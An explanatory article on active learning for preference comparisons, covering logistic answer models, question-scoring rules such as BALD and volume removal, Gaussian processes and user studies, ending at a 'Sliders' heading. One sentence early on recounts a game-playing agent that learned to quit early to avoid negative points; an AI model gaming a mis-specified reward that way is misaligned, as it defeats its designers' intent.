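# Active Learning for Preference Comparisons: Asking Human Teachers Fewer and Easier Questions

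## Comparison questions and what they ask of a teacher

Active learning for preference comparisons is a family of methods for finding out what a person values from as few comparison questions as possible. In each question, the person sees two options (sometimes more) and picks the one they prefer. Engineers use the answers to train robots and language models, market researchers use them to study what buyers want, and public agencies can use them to choose between policies.

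Transplant medicine gives a concrete case. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, reproduce a question about two patients who both need a kidney when only one is available:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 |
| Years of life gained | 25 | 25 |
| Elderly dependents | 3 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 1 |

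The person who answers is called the teacher, or the respondent in a survey. Both patients stand to gain 25 years, so the choice depends on whether three dependents and four more years of waiting outweigh twenty hours of work a week. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the aim is to learn the teacher's own trade-off well enough to predict their answers on pairs they have not seen.

### Why ask people to compare

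A reward function, which economists and survey researchers call a utility function, scores each option by how much the teacher values it. The most direct way to get one would be to write it down, but for most tasks nobody knows how. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of defining good behaviour for a household robot. It also describes what happens when designers get the formula slightly wrong, as with a game-playing agent that learned to quit early because quitting avoided negative points.

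*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports that policy-makers, too, can choose between two candidate policies but find it very hard to spell out a full set of preferences. The paper considers rules for allocating scarce housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and about 23,000 units had come free in a year.

Scoring options one at a time avoids the formula, but a lone number has no reference point. A teacher who gives one option a 7 has to remember what 7 meant twenty options ago. In a comparison, the other option is the reference point, which Kaufmann and colleagues say makes comparisons less biased and more consistent than ratings. According to Vayanos and colleagues, survey researchers often prefer to ask which of two items a respondent likes better, rather than how much better, because the simpler question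 yields fewer response errors. This doesn't prove that comparisons get closer to what people value. Ratings and rankings of the same material can disagree significantly, so the format of the question affects the answer somewhat.

Comparisons also have a cost, which is that each one tells the learner very little.

### From rewards to answers

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose, with invented weights, that a teacher gives a patient 0.5 points per elderly dependent, 0.2 per year of waiting, 0.04 per weekly hour of work and 0.1 per year of life gained. Patient A then scores 5.4 and Patient B scores 3.9. (A sum of this kind does not commit the teacher to utilitarian ethics, since the features can include things like a patient's past misbehaviour.)

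A perfectly consistent teacher with these weights would choose A every time. Real teachers waver, so most methods assume a logistic answer model, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. The gap in the example is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that this teacher picks A about 82% of the time. That probability would be 50% if the gap were zero and about 95% if it were 3.

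The formula uses only the difference between the two patients, so the 25 years of life that each would gain cancel out, and the answer to this question can't show how much the teacher cares about life years. To learn that weight, the learner has to ask about two patients who would gain different numbers of years.

The scale of the rewards matters too. Doubling every weight leaves the teacher's ranking of patients unchanged but raises the 82% to 95%, so larger rewards correspond to a more decisive teacher. Some papers represent this scale with a separate multiplier for the teacher's reliability. To fit the model, the learner looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

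The logistic model gets the general shape of people's answers right but leaves a good deal unexplained. The kidney pair comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which showed participants the same six pairs repeatedly over two weeks, shuffling the layout so that the repeats were hard to spot. In its second study, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% of the time on the three divisive pairs. On the divisive pairs, people were less consistent when the weights fitted to all their answers gave the two patients similar scores, though the correlation was moderate (0.43).

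A teacher's inconsistency can help the learner. A teacher who never errs reveals only the order of the options, but if a teacher who prefers A still picks B in 18% of comparisons between the two, the learner can also estimate how far apart they are. Kaufmann and colleagues make this point about noisy teachers in general.

### One bit per answer, at most

A two-way comparison gives the learner at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. It often gives less. If the learner is already 95% sure that the teacher will say A, the answer provides at most 0.29 bits on average, and less if the teacher's answers vary randomly.

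Each two-way answer gives at most one bit, so ten answers can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, reward functions. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies the same counting argument to rankings. Ten options can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so identifying one order takes at least 22 two-way answers. For a hundred options, the minimum is 525.

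Assumptions about the teacher can reduce the minimum number of answers needed. If each option is a point on a map whose coordinates are two known features, and the teacher ranks options by how close they are to some ideal point, most orderings are impossible. By Jamieson and Nowak's counting formula, a hundred options then have only about 12 million possible rankings, and the minimum drops from 525 answers to 24. This is largely why methods in this field describe options by a few features and learn the weights, instead of treating every option as a separate unknown.

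These are minimums, reached only if the teacher never makes a mistake and every question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. Learning from real teachers takes more questions.

### What the questions cost the teacher

The burden on a teacher has four parts: the number of questions, the effort each one takes, the waiting between them, and the wrong answers that tiredness or difficulty produces. Wrong answers also slow the learner, since they move it toward the wrong preferences and it then needs more questions to correct the error.

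Surveys that ask people to compare options typically stop at around ten questions to avoid tiring them, as Vayanos and colleagues note, so each respondent provides at most ten bits of information. Researchers who ask for far more answers tend to lose participants. Boerstler and colleagues asked for 600 answers over ten sessions, and in the second of their two studies only 29 of 82 recruits gave all of them, though some may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the questions. Projects that train a reward model (a neural network that estimates the reward function, common in work on language models) have collected anywhere from tens of answers to millions, usually from many people.

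The effort per question varies with the material. Participants in that second kidney study took a median of five to seven seconds over each repeated pair, but the patients were described only by short lists of numbers. Two long passages of text take much longer to read. Showing more than two options at once can yield a more informative answer for the time spent reading, but it demands more mental effort.

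Teachers have to wait when the learner computes each question on the spot. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), the standard robotics method requires a new optimisation and a new round of sampling for every question, and it has to ask the questions one at a time because each depends on all the earlier answers. If the teacher is sitting at a screen, it may be better to ask a fairly good question immediately than to make them wait a minute for the best one.

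Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study departed from their usual choice on the divisive pairs 12% to 14% of the time. They seem to have been hesitating over a close choice rather than rushing, since on one of those pairs they took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that broke their pattern and 9.1 seconds over answers that fit it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in a larger study of 404 people, whose answers to repeated pairs changed 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder pairs.

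"Wrong" is a slightly loose word for a flipped answer, because a teacher can change an answer after further thought as well as through fatigue or wandering attention. A learner that receives only the button press cannot distinguish these causes.

Reducing one part of the teacher's burden can increase another. Comparing two closely matched options may give the learner the information it needs to determine a preference weight, but people answer such questions slowly and inconsistently. Searching longer for the best question reduces the number of questions but makes the teacher wait longer for each one.

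### Active learning and its alternatives

Active learning is learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples a person is asked to label. For preference comparisons it runs as a loop:

1. Believe. The learner holds a belief, meaning a record of which reward functions remain plausible and how plausible each one is.
2. Score. A formula, the scoring rule, rates candidate questions by how useful their answers should be.
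3. Ask. The teacher answers the question with the best rating.
4. Update. Reward functions that made the given answer likely gain plausibility and the others lose it. Then the loop starts again.

Say the learner considers two reward functions equally plausible. The first is the one above, which gives Patient A an 82% chance of being chosen. The second puts more weight on working hours and gives A only a 30% chance. If the teacher picks A, the probability that the first function is correct rises from 50% to 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.30), or about 73%. If the teacher picks B, it falls to about 20%. If both functions had given the same odds for a pair, neither answer would have changed the learner's belief, even if the pair looked interesting to a person.

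Comparison questions have changed little over the years. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still uses two recordings of behaviour and one binary answer per question. It considers a rule that picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the reward model.

Whether active learning is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. The usual baseline is random selection, which picks from the available questions at random. It needs almost no computation and ignores earlier answers. In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues run both methods through the same procedure and change only the step that picks the next pair, so any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of questions.

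A fixed design is a set of questions chosen in full before the first answer arrives. Market researchers have long designed such questionnaires to estimate respondents' weights as precisely as possible. Vayanos and colleagues consider fixed designs useful where no computer is available, or where researchers want to compare answers across respondents. They call these questionnaires "active" too, because an algorithm selects the questions, even though it cannot adapt them to the respondent's answers.

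Adaptive questioning chooses each question, or batch of questions, after seeing the earlier answers. In an eye test, for example, the optician tries one lens after another and asks "better or worse?" Jamieson and Nowak observe that a handful of answers is enough to find one good prescription among millions. This works because the optician knows how prescriptions relate to one another and can skip those that earlier answers have ruled out. Vayanos and colleagues advise adaptive questioning wherever it is feasible.

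The word "offline" has different meanings in survey research and reinforcement learning. In survey research, offline elicitation uses a fixed design, meaning that researchers choose all the questions before anyone answers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns behaviour by trial and error from rewards, "offline" means that the learner uses an existing dataset and asks no new questions. If one team collects answers with adaptive questions and another later trains a system on the saved data, a survey researcher would call the questioning online, while a reinforcement learning researcher would call the training offline.

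## How the learner picks the next question

Active learning methods differ mainly in how they score possible questions. The rest of the loop is easiest to follow when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

### One round with a weighted sum

In the earlier kidney example, subtracting Patient B's features from Patient A's gives −20 hours of work, 0 years of life gained, +3 dependents and +4 years of waiting. The learner needs only these differences. Under the weights given earlier, the chance that the teacher picks A is 82%. A teacher who gave 0.1 points per hour of work, 0.25 per dependent and 0.1 per year of waiting would score A 0.85 points below B and pick A about 30% of the time.

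In practice, the learner's belief has to cover far more than two sets of weights. Four features with 100 possible values for each weight give 100 million combinations, and every extra feature multiplies that by 100. Most methods therefore store the belief as a sample of possible weights. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses 1,000 sets of weights, drawn so that more plausible sets appear more often. If 700 of them give a dependent more weight than a year of waiting, the learner assigns that ranking a probability of 70%.

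The options in their experiments are trajectories, which are short stretches of robot behaviour such as a car changing lanes, each summarised by a few features. Bıyık and Sadigh generate 500,000 pairs of trajectories once, work out the feature differences for each pair and reuse this pool in every round. For each pair, the learner runs the answer model once per sampled set of weights and averages the results:

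p = (1/M) × [P(left | w₁) + … + P(left | w_M)]

Here M is the number of samples, w₁ to w_M are the sampled weights, and p is the predicted chance that the teacher picks the left-hand option. The scoring rule then uses these probabilities to rate each pair.

When the answer arrives, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ P(answer | w) × old belief in w

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The learner rescales the results to add up to one, then draws 1,000 fresh samples from the new belief. Bıyık and Sadigh draw them with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights. Each step proposes a small change to the weights. The algorithm always accepts the change if the new weights are more plausible and only sometimes if they are less plausible, so the walk spends most of its time among the more plausible weights.

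Geometrically, each question makes a flat cut through the space of weights, separating those that favour the left option from those that favour the right. If the teacher never made mistakes, the learner could discard all the weights on the wrong side of the cut after each answer. Because real teachers make mistakes, an answer only makes those weights less plausible, and the plausibility of weights close to the cut barely changes.

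The learner usually starts with a belief spread evenly over all possible weights. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2022), a software library that collects many of these methods, lets researchers start with a better belief, based on demonstrations of the task, and then refine it with comparisons.

### Asking what the learner can predict least

An obvious scoring rule is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. The usual measure of this predictive uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

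h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It equals 1 when p is 50% and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain.

An example shows where the rule goes wrong. Suppose four reward functions remain plausible, all equally likely, and the learner can ask one of three questions. In Question A, functions 1 and 2 favour the left option, while 3 and 4 favour the right. In Question B, function 1 favours the left option, while the other three favour the right. In both questions, the teacher has a 0.9 probability of picking the option their reward function favours. In Question C, the two options are identical, so the teacher picks each with probability 0.5 whichever function is true.

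| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions favouring left | 1, 2 | 1 | none |
| Functions favouring right | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | none |
| Predicted chance of "left" | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Predictive uncertainty (bits) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Predictive uncertainty gives questions A and C the same score because it depends only on p, which is 50% for both. In A, p is 50% because different reward functions predict different answers. But the learner can't learn anything from an answer to C, because every reward function predicts that both answers are equally likely.

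Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the rule to problems where every measurement has the same amount of random error. The rule does no harm there, because the error affects every candidate equally. Teachers, however, answer close comparisons far more erratically than easy ones. To test this weakness, Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial task with a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two classes, and the rule performed poorly. But on many real datasets it did as well as their own method, which they take as a sign that those datasets contain little noise.

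In a related method, query by committee, the learner draws several reward functions from its belief, takes their votes on each candidate question, and asks the question with the most even split. This method has the same weakness, because a vote records which option a function scores higher but not by how much.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions for robots by a different measure, the volume that each answer removes from the set of plausible reward functions. "Volume" here means the total belief before rescaling, which starts at 1. If the teacher picks the left option, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each function by the probability of "left" under that function. The total drops to p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If the teacher picks the right option, the answer removes p.

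The score, as Bıyık and Sadigh write it, is the smaller of the two:

score = min(1 − p, p)

The learner picks the question with the highest score, so that even the less helpful answer removes a large share of the possible weights. This rule is a mild form of the worst-case reasoning that Vayanos and colleagues apply to whole questionnaires. The polyhedral method in marketing research also works by cutting down a region of possible weights. A later version of the rule, shown in the table, uses the expected volume removed, which is 2p(1 − p) for two options.

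Both versions depend only on p and peak at 50%, so they rank two-option questions exactly as predictive uncertainty does, including the mistaken ranking of Question C. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved more generally, in *Asking Easy Questions*, that a question with identical options is always among the best possible questions by volume removal.

Somewhat surprisingly, Sadigh and colleagues found that in a driving simulation the method still reached the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively. The 2019 paper attributes this to the computer rarely finding the true optimum. It gradually improves a pair of trajectories and stops at the nearest peak, where the two usually differ enough to be informative. If that is right, a more thorough search could produce worse questions. Nearly identical pairs are also a problem because they score close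 to the maximum, and user studies later found that people have trouble answering them.

### Information gain

The aim is to reduce uncertainty about the reward function, so a more direct rule measures exactly that. Information gain is the entropy of the belief now minus its expected entropy after the answer:

information gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

In the example, the four functions are equally likely, so the entropy is 2 bits. Suppose the learner asks Question A and the teacher picks the left option. The beliefs in functions 1 and 2 each become 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the beliefs in functions 3 and 4 each become 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. These four values add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives new beliefs of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Their entropy is 1.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. By symmetry, the answer "right" would give the same gain.

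Computing the gain this way is expensive, because the learner has to work out a new belief for each possible answer to every candidate question. With 500,000 candidates that means a million imaginary updates per round. Estimating the entropy of a belief from samples is also notoriously inaccurate. Houlsby and colleagues avoid both problems by rearranging the formula so that it involves only the entropy of answers:

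information gain = h(p) − E[h(P(left | w))]

The first term is the predictive uncertainty described earlier. The second is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, averaged over the learner's belief. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty caused by the teacher's inconsistency. The difference is high only when individual reward functions give confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues call this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

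The formula gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for Question A, 0.88 − 0.47 = 0.41 for B, and 1 − 1 = 0 for C, so identical options now come last. The 2019 paper describes the two terms as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the human's uncertainty when answering. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the human can give it confidently, so the formula favours easy questions without a separate term for ease. Bıyık and colleagues also show that it takes about as much computation as volume removal, so the older rule has little computational advantage.

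The second term is 0.47 bits for both A and B. When every question has the same amount of noise, subtracting this term doesn't change how the questions rank, and information gain, volume removal and predictive uncertainty all pick the same question. If the teacher never errs, the term is zero. The choice between the rules matters under the logistic answer model, because noise then varies with how close the two options are.

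The difference grows in the next round of the example. After the answer "left" to Question A, asking A again would yield only 0.21 bits, because the learner now predicts "left" with 82% probability. Question B has become more useful, at 0.53 bits, since it separates functions 1 and 2. Question C still yields no information. Yet predictive uncertainty and volume removal, which previously tied C with a better question, now rank it first, just ahead of B, because C's prediction stays at 50% while the predictions for the other questions change.

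Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight alternatives, including random selection, on artificial data, standard classification datasets and three preference tasks made from existing numerical data. BALD clearly beat random selection on both classification and preference tasks. Across the classification datasets, every other method needed more examples on average to reach 97.5% of the accuracy available from the whole pool. The closest method needed a median of 1.4 extra examples, but it used far more computation and had to know the test examples in advance. All the answers came from stored data, so these results can't show how well BALD works when the person answering is tired or confused.

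BALD also sometimes chose poor questions at the start. Houlsby and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted because it had so little data, which led BALD to choose odd examples. They suggest picking the first few questions at random.

### Counting only the uncertainty that matters

Information gain counts every bit of information about the weights equally. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, object that BALD does not account for which inputs the model will face in use, and so tends to choose data of limited relevance. They propose measuring the information gained about future predictions instead of about the model's parameters. Robotics researchers had raised a similar objection about behaviour.

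A robot's weights matter only because they determine its path, and many different weights can lead to the same path. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car that shares a three-lane road with another vehicle. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values because the car had only a few distinct things it could do. A question that separates two sets of weights with the same best path takes up the teacher's time without improving the driving.

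Their rule looks for the most costly mistake the robot might still make. Take two plausible sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, with best paths P₁ and P₂. Wilde and colleagues work with costs in place of rewards, so lower is better, and they define regret as a ratio:

regret of P₁ under w₂ = cost of P₁ under w₂ / lowest possible cost under w₂

A regret of 1 means that P₁ is as good for the teacher as the best path, and a regret of 2 means that its cost to the teacher is twice as high as necessary. The learner scores each pair of weights by adding the regret in both directions, then multiplying the sum by its belief in w₁ and by its belief in w₂. It shows the teacher the best path for each member of the highest-scoring pair. Each path is a poor choice under the weights for which the other is best, so the two should be easy to tell apart.

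Wilde and colleagues report that, in simulation, this rule learned the desired behaviour more efficiently than information gain and asked easier questions. They judged the methods by the cost of the final path, which their rule targets. That seems a reasonable measure for a robot, since its user never sees the weights. It would be less suitable for researchers who want the weights themselves, for instance to report how much people value waiting time in kidney allocation.

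The learner must be able to compute the best behaviour for any reward function it considers, which is difficult in practice. Wilde and colleagues handle this by sampling a set of weights and computing the best path for each one beforehand. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement and lets the researcher choose what counts as a difference between two reward functions.

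Their method starts with an alignment measure f(w, w′), which is high when two reward functions are alike in the way that matters. The learner then picks the question whose answer should leave it with reward functions that resemble one another:

score = Σ over answers of E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / P(answer)

The expectation is over pairs of reward functions drawn from the current belief, and P(answer) is the predicted probability of that answer. The score equals the average alignment between two random draws from the updated belief, but the learner can compute it without updating the belief, so it can use the same set of samples to score every candidate question.

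The four-function example shows how this can change the choice. Suppose functions 1 and 2 make a robot take one path, and functions 3 and 4 make it take another. Let f be 0 for two functions that lead to the same path and −1 otherwise. After the answer "left" to Question A, two random draws from the belief lead to different paths 18% of the time. Asking A again would lower that to 11% on average, while asking B would lower it only to 17%, so A is the better question by this measure. Information gain is higher for B (0.53 bits, against 0.21 for A) because it also counts what B reveals about functions 1 and 2.

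Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the general formula, in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief in w. They also tried three other measures. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers, another checks whether they rank trajectories the same way, and a third, called EPIC distance, compares reward functions while ignoring changes that leave the best behaviour the same.

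Three experiments tested the new rules in settings where the teacher answers questions about one kind of material and the learner must apply the reward to another. In a synthetic test, ten of the 15 features were distributed differently in the new material. In a simulation of a robot feeding a patient, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to position the spoon with another. In a language task, the learner asked for comparisons of Reddit comments about veterinary problems and then judged comments about philosophy, using features such as sentiment and readability. The new rules beat information gain in all three experiments.

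Simulated teachers gave all the answers, with the noise set so that about 95% matched the true reward function. The new rules could also take account of the target material, which standard information gain ignores. The experiments provide good evidence for choosing questions with the eventual use in mind, but less evidence about the common situation where the questions and the use come from the same source. Oddly, in the language task, the rule based on predicting answers did better than the rule based on rankings even when Ellis and colleagues scored both by rankings. They suggest that picking questions one at a time may be the cause.

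### Looking one question ahead

All of these rules score a question only by what its own answer is expected to achieve, not by whether that answer would make a better next question possible. Computer scientists call this greedy or myopic selection.

The methods in the APReL library all optimize only the next question, because planning further ahead takes too much computation. To look two questions ahead with 500,000 candidates, the learner would have to score all 500,000 follow-ups for each of the two possible answers to every first question. That is 500 billion scores instead of 500,000, and every further question multiplies the work by another million. Finding the best sequence is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

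For volume removal, Bıyık and Sadigh, drawing on the earlier proof by Sadigh and colleagues, state a bound on how far one-step selection can fall behind the best possible adaptive strategy. If the best strategy removes a certain volume in a given number of questions, one-step selection removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of that volume with ln(1/ε) times as many questions. This means at least 63% with the same number of questions and at least 95% with three times as many. The bound ignores sampling errors and depends on submodularity, which here means that a question never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier.

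The bound concerns volume, which is a poor measure of learning. Ten answers to Question C would shrink the volume to about a thousandth of its original size without teaching the learner anything.

It is less clear whether information gain has the same kind of guarantee. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that it does, arguing that information gain is submodular. In 2024, Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, wrote that no theoretical guarantee is known. The claims probably differ because ordinary submodularity covers questions fixed in advance. When the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, the guarantee requires diminishing returns whatever those answers are.

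Question B shows how the two conditions differ. At the start it is worth 0.41 bits. B's value rises to 0.53 if the teacher answers "left" to Question A and falls to 0.12 if the teacher answers "right". The average is 0.32, so returns diminish on average, which is enough for a fixed set of questions. The stronger condition fails because B's value rises after "left". Ellis and colleagues prove a guarantee for alignment measures that meet the stronger condition, but they note that common scoring rules do not meet it.

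Better results exist for some special cases, and Houlsby and colleagues cite work showing that one-step selection can be nearly optimal. For an ordinary noisy teacher, though, the support for one-step information gain comes mostly from experiments, where it has done well.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

A weighted sum can express only "more is better" or "less is better" for each feature. It can't express a preference for a moderate speed unless someone adds a feature such as distance from the ideal speed. If the form of the reward is wrong, even well-chosen questions will only find the best reward that form allows.

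Gaussian processes avoid fixing the form in advance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. For every option it gives an expected reward and a margin of uncertainty, and it also specifies how strongly the rewards of any two options go together. That last part comes from a formula called a kernel. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ × squared distance between x and x′)

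where x and x′ are the features of two options and θ controls how quickly the connection fades with distance. If a teacher likes one trajectory, the expected reward of similar trajectories rises too, while that of very different ones hardly moves. The learner still works with features, but it no longer needs to assume that each one pushes the reward steadily up or down.

Houlsby and colleagues showed how to use this with comparisons. They define a kernel for pairs of options, so that the learner can treat "left or right?" as an ordinary classification problem:

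k_pref((u, v), (u′, v′)) = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′)

Here u and v are the options in one question, and u′ and v′ are those in another. The minus signs ensure that swapping u and v reverses the prediction, so the chances of preferring u to v and v to u add to one.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, applied Gaussian processes to robots. They replace the logistic curve in the answer model with the very similar curve of the normal distribution, and derive a formula for information gain that the learner can evaluate directly. Two quantities matter most in it. One is the difference between the expected rewards of the two trajectories. The other is the variance of that difference:

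g = Var(r(left)) + Var(r(right)) − 2 Cov(r(left), r(right))

The best questions have a small expected difference and a large g. By the learner's estimate, either trajectory is then about equally likely to be better, and the gap between them may well be wide. If the two trajectories are identical, g and the information gain are both zero.

After the teacher answers, the exact updated belief is no longer a Gaussian process, so the learner has to approximate it. Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which is fast. Houlsby and colleagues had tested such approximations on a cancer classification dataset. With the Laplace approximation, the example their method chose carried about 41% less information than the best one available. With expectation propagation, which is slower, the loss was under 8%. One classification dataset is weak evidence about robots, but it suggests that faster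 updates could waste some of the teacher's answers.

The first experiments simulated a driving task and a robot that tosses a capsule into a basket. When the simulated teacher's reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process learned it better than a weighted-sum model did. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process could reach the same performance. Active selection beat random selection in both tasks.

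That last result depends partly on the test set. Most randomly generated trajectories are dull, such as a car that drifts a little forwards and backwards, so Bıyık and colleagues filtered the set to make it more varied. They acknowledge that with a much larger test set, full of dull trajectories, random questions could look as good as active ones or better.

Ten users then tested the method by teaching a Fetch robot, a one-armed mobile robot, to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each user privately gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. This task is hard for a weighted sum of speed and angle because the sum is always highest at a corner of the allowed range, so it can never rank a target in the middle highest.

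Each user answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 for each of three methods and five random ones for testing. Afterwards the robot played the best shot according to each method, and the user rated each one from 1 to 9.

| Method | Correct predictions | Average rating of the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
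| Weighted sum, active questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures, but the study was small. Ten users answered five test questions each, so the gap in accuracy is 37 correct predictions against 31, out of 50. Random questions with a Gaussian process led to higher-rated shots than carefully chosen questions with a weighted sum, so in this task the form of the reward model seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of questions.

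Gaussian processes require a lot of computation when options have many features, and the simulations used only four for driving and two for tossing. Somebody still has to choose those features, since raw recordings of a robot's movement contain far too many numbers. Neural networks can learn from these recordings, but they have too many parameters to calculate their uncertainty exactly, so researchers often estimate it by training several networks and checking where they disagree.

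## Questions that people can answer easily, and when to stop asking

Every scoring rule depends on a person being able to answer the question it picks. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The user's favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would halve this range by asking the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, but nobody watching could see the difference.

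A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at 5, just as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does. Suppose the reward drops by one point for every metre per second away from the user's favourite speed, and the favourite is 3. The user then prefers 4.9 to 5.1 by only 0.2 points, and the logistic answer model predicts that they will choose 4.9 55% of the time. They prefer 2 to 8 by 4 points, and the model predicts that they will choose 2 98% of the time. Averaged over all possible favourites, an answer to the narrow question provides about 0.007 bits and an answer to the wide one about 0.76, so the learner would need roughly a hundred narrow answers to match one wide answer.

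The kidney studies found that people also take longer to answer near-ties. The harm from the wrong answers depends on the learner's model of how the teacher answers. If the model correctly predicts that the teacher will guess, the answer hardly changes the learner's belief, and the main loss is the teacher's effort. If the model overestimates the teacher's reliability, the guesses push the belief in the wrong direction.

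An easy question can still teach the learner almost nothing. Nearly everyone would rather see a robot put a plate on the table than drop it, so the learner can already predict the answer. Information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the teacher's expected uncertainty, so it is low both for questions like this and for questions the teacher finds hard. In the speed example, the learner's uncertainty is 1 bit for either question, but the teacher's expected uncertainty is 0.99 bits for the narrow question and 0.24 for the wide one.

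Here, "easy" means only that the answer model predicts a confident choice. Two patients who differ on eight features may have very different total rewards and still be hard to compare in one's head. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person answering.

### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: driving, tossing a capsule into a basket, reaching past obstacles with a robot arm, and an abstract control problem. They drew 100 random reward functions for the simulated teachers. Information gain learned the reward weights faster in all four tasks, and the teachers gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on.

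However, information gain reduced wrong answers only slightly compared with random questions. Two randomly chosen trajectories usually differ enough for a teacher to prefer one. The near-tie problem seems to arise mostly when a learner searches hard for questions whose answers it can't predict.

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in the experiment with a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features, which were described in plain language. This was meant to encourage them to be consistent. For each task they answered 30 questions, 15 chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. After every question they rated the ease of the choice from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

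Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, and information gain avoided most of these. The difference in the number of such pairs was statistically significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot.

At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched the best trajectory according to each learned reward function. They preferred the trajectory from the reward function learned through information gain (p < 0.05), so asking easier questions did not make learning worse. This is fairly good evidence against volume removal, which has a known fault. But the study did not include random questions, so it can't show that active questions are easier for people than random ones.

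### Adding an "about equal" button

A teacher who sees no difference between two options has to guess if the only buttons are "left" and "right". Bıyık and colleagues therefore tried a third button, "about equal". They model it with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the teacher can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (r(A) − r(B))))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

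If δ is 0, the teacher never presses the third button and the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model. The table shows the model's predictions for δ = 1, the value used in the paper's simulations. A wrong answer here means choosing the option with the lower reward.

| Gap in reward | Wrong answers with two buttons | Wrong answers with three buttons | "About equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 25% | 46% |
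| 1 | 27% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The "about equal" button sped up learning in the simulations, partly because the "about equal" answers are themselves informative. They suggest that the teacher's weights lie close to the boundary between weights that favor one option and weights that favor the other, so the learner can treat weights far from that boundary as less likely. When Bıyık and colleagues discarded these answers, learning slowed in three of the four tasks but changed very little in the abstract control problem.

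People differ in how small a difference they notice, and a learner usually won't know a person's threshold δ in advance. The button still helped when the simulated teachers had thresholds anywhere from 0 to 2 and the learner had to allow for all of them, although the learner did better when it knew the threshold.

### Sliders

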